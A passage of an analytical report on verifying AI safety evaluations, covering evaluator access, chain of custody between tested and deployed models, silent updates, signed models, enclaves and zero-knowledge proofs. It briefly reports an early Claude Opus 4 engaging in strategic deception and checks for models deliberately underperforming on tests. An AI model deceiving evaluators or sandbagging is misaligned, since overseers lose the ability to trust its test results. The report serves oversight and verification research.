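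The companies defend limits on verifiers' access mostly by citing the need to protect secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, including details of computing power and training. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because verifiers may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details after an internal review if there is a strong reason. METR keeps its verification team's work from its other researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects.

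According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also says in its explanation that some investigations need sustained on-site work with sensitive systems, while others need only a released model or public documents. These differences are a fair reason to give Transluce less access than a group investigating a whole training run, but a weaker reason to prevent a group from speaking to an employee who has relevant information.

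Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes OpenAI's agreements but judges that they fall short of Altman's promise. That seems right. OpenAI admitted these groups voluntarily, and the work the agreements describe is valuable. But the promise matters to relying parties, who might have given more weight to a clean report from people with an employee's access.

A dispute in early December showed how much can depend on the wording of an agreement. OpenAI had announced that Apollo would assess four claims: that training had not encouraged models to undermine safeguards, that strong tests did not provoke them to do so, that they had not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect reasoning behind such an attempt. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as limited to "one part of one model's training",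 according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale said that such limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive conclusion. OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

If Meinke is right, Apollo might still be able to say whether that part of the training rewarded bad behaviour. It could not say much about what other models had done while OpenAI's employees were using them. Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and each of its two reports is to list the questions it could not assess.

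## Chain of custody from the tested model to the model in use

Even a verifier with full access tests one version of a model, in one setup, over a few days or weeks. The developer may then train the model further, compress it or rewrite its instructions before customers use it. People who rely on the test result need to know whether they are using the tested model and, if not, what changed.

Police face a similar problem with drugs. The powder a chemist analyses must be the powder officers seized, even after months in transit and storage. Forensic scientists therefore keep a chain of custody. The glossary entry *Chain Of Custody* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines this as a "chronological record of the transfer, handling and storage of an item" from its collection to its return or disposal. SNIA's definition for digital evidence, *chain of custody*, adds the name of each person who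 handled the evidence and the purpose of each transfer.

NIST's *Evidence Management Steering Committee Report* (2025), which gives the views of a group of practitioners rather than official policy, describes the usual steps in a chain of custody. Whoever collects an item opens a record for it, then packages, marks and seals it so that nobody can confuse it with another item or open it unnoticed. They check the package against the paperwork, and staff at the evidence store check it again on arrival. Every later transfer gets its own entry in the record, and someone has to account for any gap in the entries.

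### What a missing link means

Courts can admit evidence despite a gap in its custody record. In *U.S. v. Grant* (1992), a federal appeal from New York, the Second Circuit considered two packages that customs inspectors had found strapped to an airline passenger. The packages left an airport vault on 9 January 1991 and reached a government laboratory on 23 January, but no record showed where they were for those 14 days. Sharon Grant, who had travelled with the passenger, argued that the chemist might have tested something else.

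The court upheld her conviction. The packages had weighed exactly 3,122.3 grams at both the vault and the laboratory, a quick test at the airport had also indicated heroin, and nothing suggested tampering. The gap weakened the chemist's evidence, but other facts helped to fill it. The Fifth Circuit (2010) restated the general rule in a cocaine case, that a break "simply goes to the weight of the evidence, not its admissibility". NIST's committee warns that a bad enough break can still leave an item with no value in court.

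Laboratories that test transport workers for drugs have less discretion. Under US Department of Transportation (DOT) rules, a missing custody form, a broken seal or a mismatched identification number is a "fatal flaw", and the reviewing doctor must cancel the test. Under federal regulations, a cancelled test is neither positive nor negative. If the collector split the specimen between two sealed bottles, DOT sometimes lets the laboratory use the second when the seal on the first is broken.

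Both approaches would make sense for AI. If no record connects a safety test to the model in use, the result should count as neither a pass nor a fail for that model, like a cancelled drug test. A regulator that can't wait for a new test could look, as the court did, for independent facts that make it unlikely the model was switched.

### A sample log

The following log is invented, and the hashes are shortened to four characters.

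| Date | Step | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Checkpoint | Training team saves the weights, hash 7c1e |
| 2 March | Transfer | Evaluation team copies the weights and recomputes the hash: 7c1e |
| 3 March | Test setup | Test code version 4.2, hash b83f; system prompt version 14; safety filters off |
| 3–5 March | Test run | A named engineer runs 2,000 questions, restarts 12 after a network fault and keeps both attempts |
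| 5 March | Raw outputs | File containing every answer, hash 19da |
| 9 March | Report | 1.2% of answers harmful; cites outputs 19da |
| 11 March | Release decision | Two named approvers accept weights 7c1e with safety filters version 9 |
| 16 March | Model served | Weights e402; system prompt version 14; safety filters version 9 on |

The weights approved on 11 March are not the weights served on 16 March. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the developer compressing the model to make it cheaper to run. In that case the log needs another entry, showing who compressed the model, with what software, and that the input was 7c1e and the output was e402. The developer should also repeat at least part of the test on e402.

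Keeping the raw outputs lets a second person score the same answers. Without them, a verifier who doubted the 1.2% figure would have to rerun the whole test, and might get a different result by chance.

A developer can legitimately test a model with its safety filters off and turn them on for customers, if the log records this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports many results for the model without such safeguards, because the company wants the model itself to meet its safety standard, but its tests of responses to under-18s had the age-specific protections on. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI expects customers to see fewer harmful answers than some of its tests found, because those tests left out other layers of protection. A test with the filters off is also more relevant to the risk that thieves will steal the weights and run them without any filters.

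Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, states that its results come from the final version of the model, with safeguards included, unless otherwise noted. This statement links the tested model to the model in use, which many system cards don't do, but readers still have to take it on trust.

### Why the weights are only part of the system

Even if the two hashes in the log had matched, the model might have behaved differently for customers than for testers, because its answers also depend on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than when other companies' software used the model without a system prompt.

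Safety filters can change how a model performs even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Both have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. When those safeguards trigger, it scores about as well as Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. A verifier who checked only a hash of the weights therefore could not tell the model that Anthropic considers suitable for everyone from the one that it does not.

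With routing, the developer's software chooses which of several models answers each request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasons for longer. Smaller versions take over once a customer reaches a usage limit. OpenAI also retrains the router continuously. Even a customer who knew the hash of every model in the system might not know which one had answered a particular question.

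Compression usually means quantisation, or storing each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to four reduces the number of values a parameter can take from 65,536 to 16. Quantisation often changes a model's answers only slightly, but it gives the file a completely different hash. A verifier who sees a different hash therefore knows that the file has changed, but not whether the change matters.

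The tools and software around a model, often called the harness or scaffold, affect what it can do, as OpenAI explains in its advice on outside evaluations. For example, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, measured GPT-6 Astra at 63% with its standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one.

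### The Silent Updates study

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) investigated how much of this chain outsiders can see. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects how a system behaves towards users and that no public disclosure links to a named version and date. Their sample contained nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, which run models for customers (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

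They wrote 29 questions for developers and four for hosts. The developer questions covered topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and whether published safety tests identify the model tested. One person scored all the answers from public documents and ordinary use of each company's API, the connection through which other software uses a model. That person recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence and used archived web pages to reconstruct what companies had said up to a year earlier. A co-author then audited whether the evidence supported the scores.

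Developers scored 16.4 points out of 37 on average, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. The individual findings are more informative than the totals:

| What outsiders could find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered versions in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of how to stay on an exact version | 5 of 9 |
| A public map from general model names to exact versions | 2 of 9 |
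| A safety document that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to trace an API response to the test of that version | 0 of 9 |

The map matters because a general name can refer to different models over time. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months, so customers who never changed their software still used a succession of models.

The chain typically breaks where published results don't identify the exact version tested, as happened with GPT-5. OpenAI published extensive safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but API customers could select a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Abraham and Bucknall found that the system card did not specify which dated version had produced the results. Anthropic came closest to a complete chain, because its card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports tests of the final released version. However, some of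 the dangerous-capability figures were the highest scores from several internal versions, and outsiders could not confirm which version the API was running.

Eight of the nine developers kept a public change log, but the logs recorded launches and prices much more reliably than changes in behaviour. Only three or four developers (the paper gives both numbers) described behaviour changes for particular versions, and only two flagged changes relevant to safety. Seven developers also ran a public chatbot, and none disclosed which exact version it used.

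Hosts can also introduce differences. Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so a safety result from one service may not hold on the other. Only Together AI said how heavily it had compressed each model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A developer that promises to withdraw a faulty model would therefore have to say whether the promise covers its hosts.

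Because the study relied on public information, it can't show what records the companies keep internally. Every developer in the sample might have a log as good as the invented one above, and Abraham and Bucknall say that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. The study also didn't measure how often silent updates happen. DeepSeek's ten releases show that the same name can refer to different models over time, but they weren't silent updates because DeepSeek listed them in its release notes.

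A co-author audited the first scorer's evidence but did not score independently, so another rater might have scored borderline cases differently. Meta's API was only partly open during the study, which may partly explain its low total. But these limitations do little to weaken the finding that matters most to relying parties. The researchers looked for a complete chain of custody at nine developers and found none, so a hospital's purchasing department is unlikely to find one.

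### When the tested and released models differed

The best-known mismatch dates from April 2025, when Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Its launch announcement, reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. Meta had earned that score with an "experimental chat version" that differed from the version people could download.

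In a statement reproduced by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

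Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental", and LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that readers had no indication that the result did not apply to the freely available model. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

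More often, developers test a version that is almost finished. In December 2024, OpenAI listed tests of its o1 model on both a "near-final checkpoint" and the version released on 5 December. According to a copy of OpenAI's *Scope of testing*, the later training mainly improved how the model followed instructions and formatted its answers, and OpenAI judged that its earlier safety results still applied. OpenAI may well have been right, but it was judging changes it had made to its own model. The reporting also confused readers. Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* collected complaints that o1 appeared to score worse than its preview version. It also quoted an informal post by "Roon", the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee, who wrote that some of the benchmark results did not come from the released model.

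Evaluators have continued to test models before they are finished. Apollo Research tested near-final checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and what it calls a "representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5. Developers have a good reason for this, since testing only the finished model would delay each release by the full length of the tests. But "near-final" could describe a model that needed one more day of training on formatting or one about to undergo a new round of safety training.

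A mismatch can also make a released model look worse than it is. In 2025 Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. Anthropic trained the model further before release, so customers could not assume that this finding, or a favourable one, described the model they were using.

Pooling results from several versions of a model can make the evidence about the released version look stronger than it is. Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from tests for dangerous capabilities to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 had deliberately underperformed, and found no explicit cases. According to the passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the transcripts came from four versions: two partly trained ones, the final one, and a "helpful-only" one, which Anthropic trains without safeguards. With no cases in 1,000, the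 true rate is probably below 0.3%, assuming the check would have recognised every case. If only a quarter of the transcripts came from the final version, the limit for that version rises to 1.2%. Pooling was still reasonable for judging the tests as a whole.

OpenAI changed several scores in its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra after publishing it. Forlini found that Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI also raised an older model's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered reversing the change because the higher figure came from a reasoning setting that customers couldn't buy. The company said that most scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, scaffold and run, which is a good reason to publish all three with each score.

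The system card for Astra has a public change log. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected results on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. OpenAI also warns in the card that the comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than those tested at launch. Two cards can therefore give different scores for "GPT-5.6 Sol" even if both are correct.

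### Signed models and supply-chain records

Software companies already have tools that could supply several of the missing links. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing AI models. It hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so anyone who downloads the model can detect an altered or missing file.

A developer could use the same method for a whole system:

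$$F = H\bigl(H(\text{weights}) \,\|\, H(\text{system prompt}) \,\|\, H(\text{filters}) \,\|\, H(\text{router}) \,\|\, H(\text{settings})\bigr)$$

If *F* changes, comparing the component hashes shows which part of the system changed. A safety report could name *F* instead of "GPT-5". The developer would have to publish only the hashes of the system prompt and filters, not their contents.

A valid signature does not rule out tampering that happened before the product was signed. In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into a software product made by SolarWinds while the company's computers were building it. SolarWinds then distributed the infected update with its own valid signature, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it.

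Supply-chain records therefore cover the steps as well as the product. Each record contains the hash of what went into a step, the hash of what came out, a description of the step and a signature from the person or computer responsible. The chain is unbroken if

$$\text{output}_i = \text{input}_{i+1}$$

for every step *i*. In the sample log this condition fails between the release decision and the model served, and software could have noticed the mismatch before any customer used the model.

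The record of a step can still be false, so a verifier should repeat some steps. Training a large model again would cost millions of dollars and probably produce slightly different weights. Compression costs much less to repeat. If the developer has recorded the software and settings, and the method involves no randomness, a verifier can compress 7c1e and check whether the result is e402.

These tools work best when customers hold the files. API customers receive only the model's answers, so they have no files to hash. Replicate goes further than the other companies in the Silent Updates sample by identifying each version with a hash and keeping old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall say that an evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the version in use is bit-for-bit identical to the one tested. This seems slightly too strong, because the customer still relies on Replicate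 to run the version that the hash identifies. Verifying this would require evidence from the computer running the model, such as a hardware attestation.

### Detecting changes from behaviour

Outsiders can also look for changes in a model's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test in which an outsider sends the same prompts to an API and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. The paper compares methods for doing this, using a million answers collected from five models, including compressed versions.

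A dishonest company could make this harder by using a cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so with probability *q*, the distribution of answers a customer sees is

$$\pi_{\text{served}} = (1-q)\,\pi_{\text{declared}} + q\,\pi_{\text{substitute}}.$$

Suppose a company sends 10% of requests to a substitute model. A tester who sends 30 prompts has a 96% chance of getting at least one answer from the substitute, but one odd answer among 30 is weak evidence of substitution. The company could also recognise test prompts and send those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore describes a test designed to detect partial substitution with few requests, using prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

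Both methods need a copy of the genuine model, which outsiders don't have for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), avoid this requirement by comparing an API with its own past behaviour. Their method, B3IT, looks for prompts on which the model is almost evenly balanced between two possible next words. If *d* is the difference between the model's internal scores for the two words, and *T* is a setting that controls randomness, the model chooses the first word with probability

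$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}.$$

At *d* = 0 this probability is 50%. If *T* is 0.1 and a small update raises *d* by 0.1, the probability rises to 73%, which an outsider can detect with a modest number of requests. On a prompt where *d* was already 2, the same update would have no visible effect, because the model would choose the first word almost every time both before and after the update. In tests on deliberately altered models, B3IT performed about as well as methods that need more information from the API, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the model's answers.

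Detecting a change doesn't reveal its cause or whether it affects safety. Detecting no change also doesn't show that the model in use is the one in the safety report, since the company could have released a different model from the start. Frequent monitoring also produces false alarms, and a daily test that wrongly reports a change 5% of the time will do so about 18 times a year.

Contracts can also obstruct verification. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either expressly or through broader rules against using a service to build competing products. Cohere had the study's highest percentage score, after excluding questions about chatbots that didn't apply to it, yet its terms expressly prohibit benchmarking. They propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. Without such protection,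 a company could publish a detailed attestation and forbid its customers to check it.

### When a change should end an attestation

If any change to a system cancelled its attestation, few attestations would last a week. If no change did, a developer could test a cautious model in March and rely on the result for a reckless one in December. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own consequence:

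- A capability trigger requires a full new evaluation. It applies if scores on a set of benchmarks move beyond a threshold, if the model's refusals change significantly on a fixed safety test, or if a new dangerous capability appears.
- A drift trigger requires the developer to update its documentation. It applies if answers to a large set of prompts change by more than a set amount under the same model name.
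- A component trigger requires the developer to log and disclose the change within a fixed time. It applies to changes in system prompts, filters, routing, tools and other parts of the system around the weights.

The paper offers its thresholds only as illustrations, and notes that developers might train a model to do well on the reference tests while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Rotating the tests, or letting outsiders use secret ones, would help. The capability trigger is also hard to apply, because a developer can't tell that a capability has changed until it tests for it, so every update would need at least a short test. That test should cover the whole system with its filters on. Otherwise, a developer could switch off an important filter and only have to log the change.

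It also matters which earlier version the developer compares each new one with. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when a verifier tests it, and the trigger is a fall of one percentage point. Ten updates then lower the rate by 0.4 points each. If the developer compares each version with the previous one, no update sets off the trigger, even though the model ends up refusing only 95% of harmful requests and complying with five times as many as before. Comparing every version with the one the verifier tested would have set off the trigger at the third update.

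An attestation can include these rules as expiry conditions. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse when an important assumption stops being true, which would work well with a system fingerprint. An attestation could cover fingerprint *F* and any version that differs only in listed, minor ways, and expire after six months regardless. The time limit would account for changes outside the developer's control, such as a new technique for getting past an unchanged model's filters.

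Developers can object that they update their systems too often for testing ever to finish. Under the EU's Code of Practice, quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that this model came out only six weeks after Opus 4.7, with a 244-page system card. A developer that also changed its system prompt every week would replace the system several times before a full test of the first version was complete.

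This is a strong objection to repeating every test after every change, which few people would want. Suppose a developer makes 50 updates a year, a full evaluation takes 20 days and a short one takes a day. Fully evaluating every update would take 1,000 days. If only three updates need a full evaluation and the other 47 get the short one, the total falls to 107 days. Anthropic already varies its effort in a similar way. It may skip demanding studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, if a new model is no more capable than earlier ones and the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

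The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-based medical devices agree with it in advance on certain future changes and the tests each change must pass. The maker can then update the device within those limits without applying again. An AI developer and its verifier could agree on a similar plan, which might allow new wording in the system prompt but not access to new tools.

Urgent repairs need an exception. If a developer discovers that a simple trick gets past its filters, it should fix them immediately rather than leave them broken to preserve an attestation. It could log the repair at once and finish the short test within a few days.

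Whoever decides which changes are minor shouldn't be the person who wants to release them. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX described a new flight-control system that could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The system played a part in two crashes that killed 346 people, and the *Seattle Times* reported that some of the regulator's engineers learned of the higher figure only after the first crash.

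## Proving that an evaluation was run as reported

A developer can keep a complete record of which model it tested and still misreport the test. It might drop the questions the model failed, swap in an easier set or enter a better score. A verifier could catch all of this by running the test again, but that would put the model and the questions on the same computer, and the developer does not want to hand over the model, nor the verifier the questions.

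The developer wants to protect the weights, which are expensive to produce and dangerous if stolen. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading developer's weights so that it could keep its test questions private.

The verifier wants to keep the questions secret, because a model that has seen them in training can memorise the answers. If a model that would otherwise score 60% has memorised a fifth of the answers, its score rises to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100%, or 68%. Leaks are worse for safety tests, because a developer that knew the 500 dangerous requests in a test could train its model to refuse only those, and the model would pass without becoming any safer.

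Test questions can leak accidentally. Trask and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence in 2024 that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models they examined. Testing through an API doesn't prevent leaks, because the developer's computers receive the questions as readable text. The verifier has no way to check a developer's promise not to keep them.

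### Signed records and the signing key

The easiest improvement is software that records a test as it runs and signs the record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric does this for AI agents. In ten trial scenarios, it captured every expected model and tool call, but only about 65% of all the evidence each scenario should have produced, because it doesn't yet cover some kinds of event.

Whoever holds the signing key, though, can sign a false record. When a developer tests its own model, the keyholder usually works for the developer. A stronger scheme keeps the key somewhere the developer can't reach, such as inside a chip.

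### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Trask and colleagues describe how it earns an outsider's trust:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
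2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. An operator who looks at the memory sees only scrambled data.
3. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the test program, hashes the next layer before starting it.
4. The chip signs all these hashes, along with a nonce from the verifier and a new public key that the enclave has just created. This is the hardware attestation.
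5. The verifier checks the certificate and the nonce, then compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to.
6. If everything matches, the verifier uses the enclave's public key to encrypt the questions and sends them. Only that enclave can decrypt them.

A hash is useful only if the verifier knows which software it identifies. The usual solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the public source code and get an identical file with the same hash. If the operator substitutes different software, one honest person who repeats the build can expose it.

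The software must also be safe, because an enclave would produce a valid attestation even if its program emailed the questions to the developer. Verifiers therefore have to read the code or rely on somebody who has.

Cloud companies already sell services of this kind. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes one from Microsoft, which runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved.

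### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, applied this technology to safety tests. The developer encrypts its weights and loads them into an enclave. The auditor, who has agreed the test with a regulator, does the same with the test program and the questions. Neither side can read what the other has loaded. The enclave runs the test in an isolated compartment, so that malicious code from either side can't interfere with the hashing, and produces a single overall result, *R*. The signed output is in effect

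$$A = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\bigl(\text{platform hashes} \,\|\, H(\text{model}) \,\|\, H(\text{test program and questions}) \,\|\, H(R)\bigr).$$

The attestation records that a machine running this software tested the model with this hash on the test with that hash and got the result *R*. The paper's simplified pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes *R* alongside them. A working system would have to sign *R* too, or someone could attach a different score. The enclave sends the attestation to a public log and shuts down. A further step lets customers check that the model answering them has the hash in the log.

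The design assumes that some attackers can intercept, alter or fake messages on the network, and that others control the machine and can copy its memory or return it to an earlier state. It does not try to stop attackers from blocking the test. Everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, which was Amazon in the prototype. The parties could repeat the test on several vendors' hardware and let readers choose which attestation to believe. But each enclave would need a copy of the weights and questions, so a flaw in any one of them could leak both.

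For the prototype, the researchers used the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, and compressed it to four bits per parameter. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; XSum, which asks for summaries of news articles; and ToxicChat, which contains provocative messages from users. They compared the enclave with an ordinary processor and with a graphics processor (GPU) running the uncompressed model.

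| | Enclave, four cores | No enclave, four cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave reduced speed by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the delay came from not using a GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for the ordinary processor without the enclave. At the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. A test that produced a million tokens would cost only $58 but take more than six days.

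Compression may be a bigger problem than cost. The enclave can do the compression and sign the hashes of both versions, which proves that the compressed model came from the full one but not that the two behave alike. The MMLU scores suggest that they behave slightly differently. A test for dangerous knowledge run on the compressed model could therefore make the full model look safer than it is.

Publishing only an overall result protects the questions but makes the test harder to examine. If the model gives 12 toxic answers out of 500, nobody can rescore them or tell from the log whether they were mild insults or instructions for a crime. An auditor could let the enclave send the full answers to a named reviewer, as Google did in a later trial.

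### Google's trial with secret questions

Trask and colleagues, about half of whom work at Google, used newer hardware to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. The enclave included an Nvidia H100, a GPU that can work on protected data. The test prompts, which no model had ever processed, came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, the research institute where Miles Brundage works, held the keys, decrypted the answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private prompts.

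The researchers believe this was the first use of the technology to protect both an advanced company model and another organisation's private test. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the British institute, used the small, public model GPT-2 and five sample questions. The researchers cite an overhead of less than 5% for the newer hardware, compared with 100% for the Cambridge prototype. The trial shows that the method can work, but not how safe the model is, because they don't report its scores.

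Google also didn't want to reveal how its software runs the model, but AVERI needed to know that this software couldn't copy the questions out of the enclave. The proposed solution lets the developer hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only functions from a permitted list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and never open a network connection.

In practice, Google's software relied on too many private functions for AVERI to inspect all of the code, and AVERI accepted the arrangement anyway. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the individual builds of the operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the hardware attestation. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. Here the cloud provider was also the developer under test, so AVERI still relied considerably on Google's honesty.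 Using the enclave was probably still better than sending the questions through an API. Running the test on another company's cloud would be a worthwhile next step.

Researchers with physical access to some protected hardware have defeated its protections, and a developer that controls the machines running the test might be able to do the same. Using a neutral data centre would reduce this risk. The verifier can also refuse any chip whose attestation shows outdated firmware.

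The trial used a single GPU. Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to the clusters of GPUs that the largest models need. They found that legal agreements and code reviews now delay these tests more than computing does.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For a safety test, the statement might be, "I have model weights with this hash, and the model refuses 931 of these 1,000 questions." The developer first publishes the hash, which commits the developer to one model, and later supplies the proof. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed publishing test results this way. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar design, in which the proof covers the whole calculation,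 including the score.

It may seem odd that anyone could check a calculation without repeating it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and a simple check for one multiplication gives the flavour. Suppose the developer claims that *AB* = *C*, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. Repeating the multiplication takes about *n*³ steps. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

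$$A(Br) = Cr,$$

which takes about 3*n*² steps. When *n* is 8,000, that is 192 million steps instead of 512 billion. If *C* is wrong and the arithmetic works with remainders after division by a prime number *p*, the error escapes notice with probability at most 1/*p*. For a prime of about two billion, that is one chance in two billion.

A full proof combines such checks for every step of the model's calculation. The developer first commits to all the intermediate values by hashing them, so it can't adjust them to suit the checks. It then calculates the random challenges from those hashes, so no verifier has to be present. The developer uses random masking to hide the weights.

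However, this protects only the developer's secret, because the developer has to see the verifier's questions to run the model on them. If the verifier reveals the questions only after the developer has published the hash, the developer can't train the committed model on them. The developer can still train its next model on them, so the verifier has to write new questions each time. An enclave can keep both the weights and the questions secret.

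### What the newest proofs can handle

Proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick.

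In November 2026, Anthropic and academic and industry partners released FlashProve, which handles the same model far more quickly. The performance figures below are from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a system that handles smaller models but accepts longer texts.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
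|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds (Qwen2.5) |
| Time compared with ordinary running | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds or more |
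| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

FlashProve reaches 110 tokens per second by working on 24 requests at once. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different verification system, cites 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove one new token after a 1,024-token prompt. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so its computation is easier to prove than you would expect from its total size.

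Even so, the overhead seems tolerable for a test, which a developer runs once rather than for millions of users. FlashProve would take about 26 hours on one GPU to prove 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each, and the proofs would fill about 188 gigabytes.

The 1,024-token length limit is more serious, because a test in which an agent spends hours trying to break into a computer network produces far more than that. By default, each FlashProve proof covers only one token of the answer. That is enough for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter, but not for judging whether a long reply contains a workable recipe for poison. A looser optional check covers every token of the reply. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this check made no measurable difference to speed.

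Sable covers whole replies but reveals a little about the weights with each proof. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose them completely, so he recommends the system for models whose weights are already public. An auditor could download such a model and run the test for about a fortieth of the cost of the proof. Sable therefore seems more useful for checking whether a hosting company ran the model it advertised.

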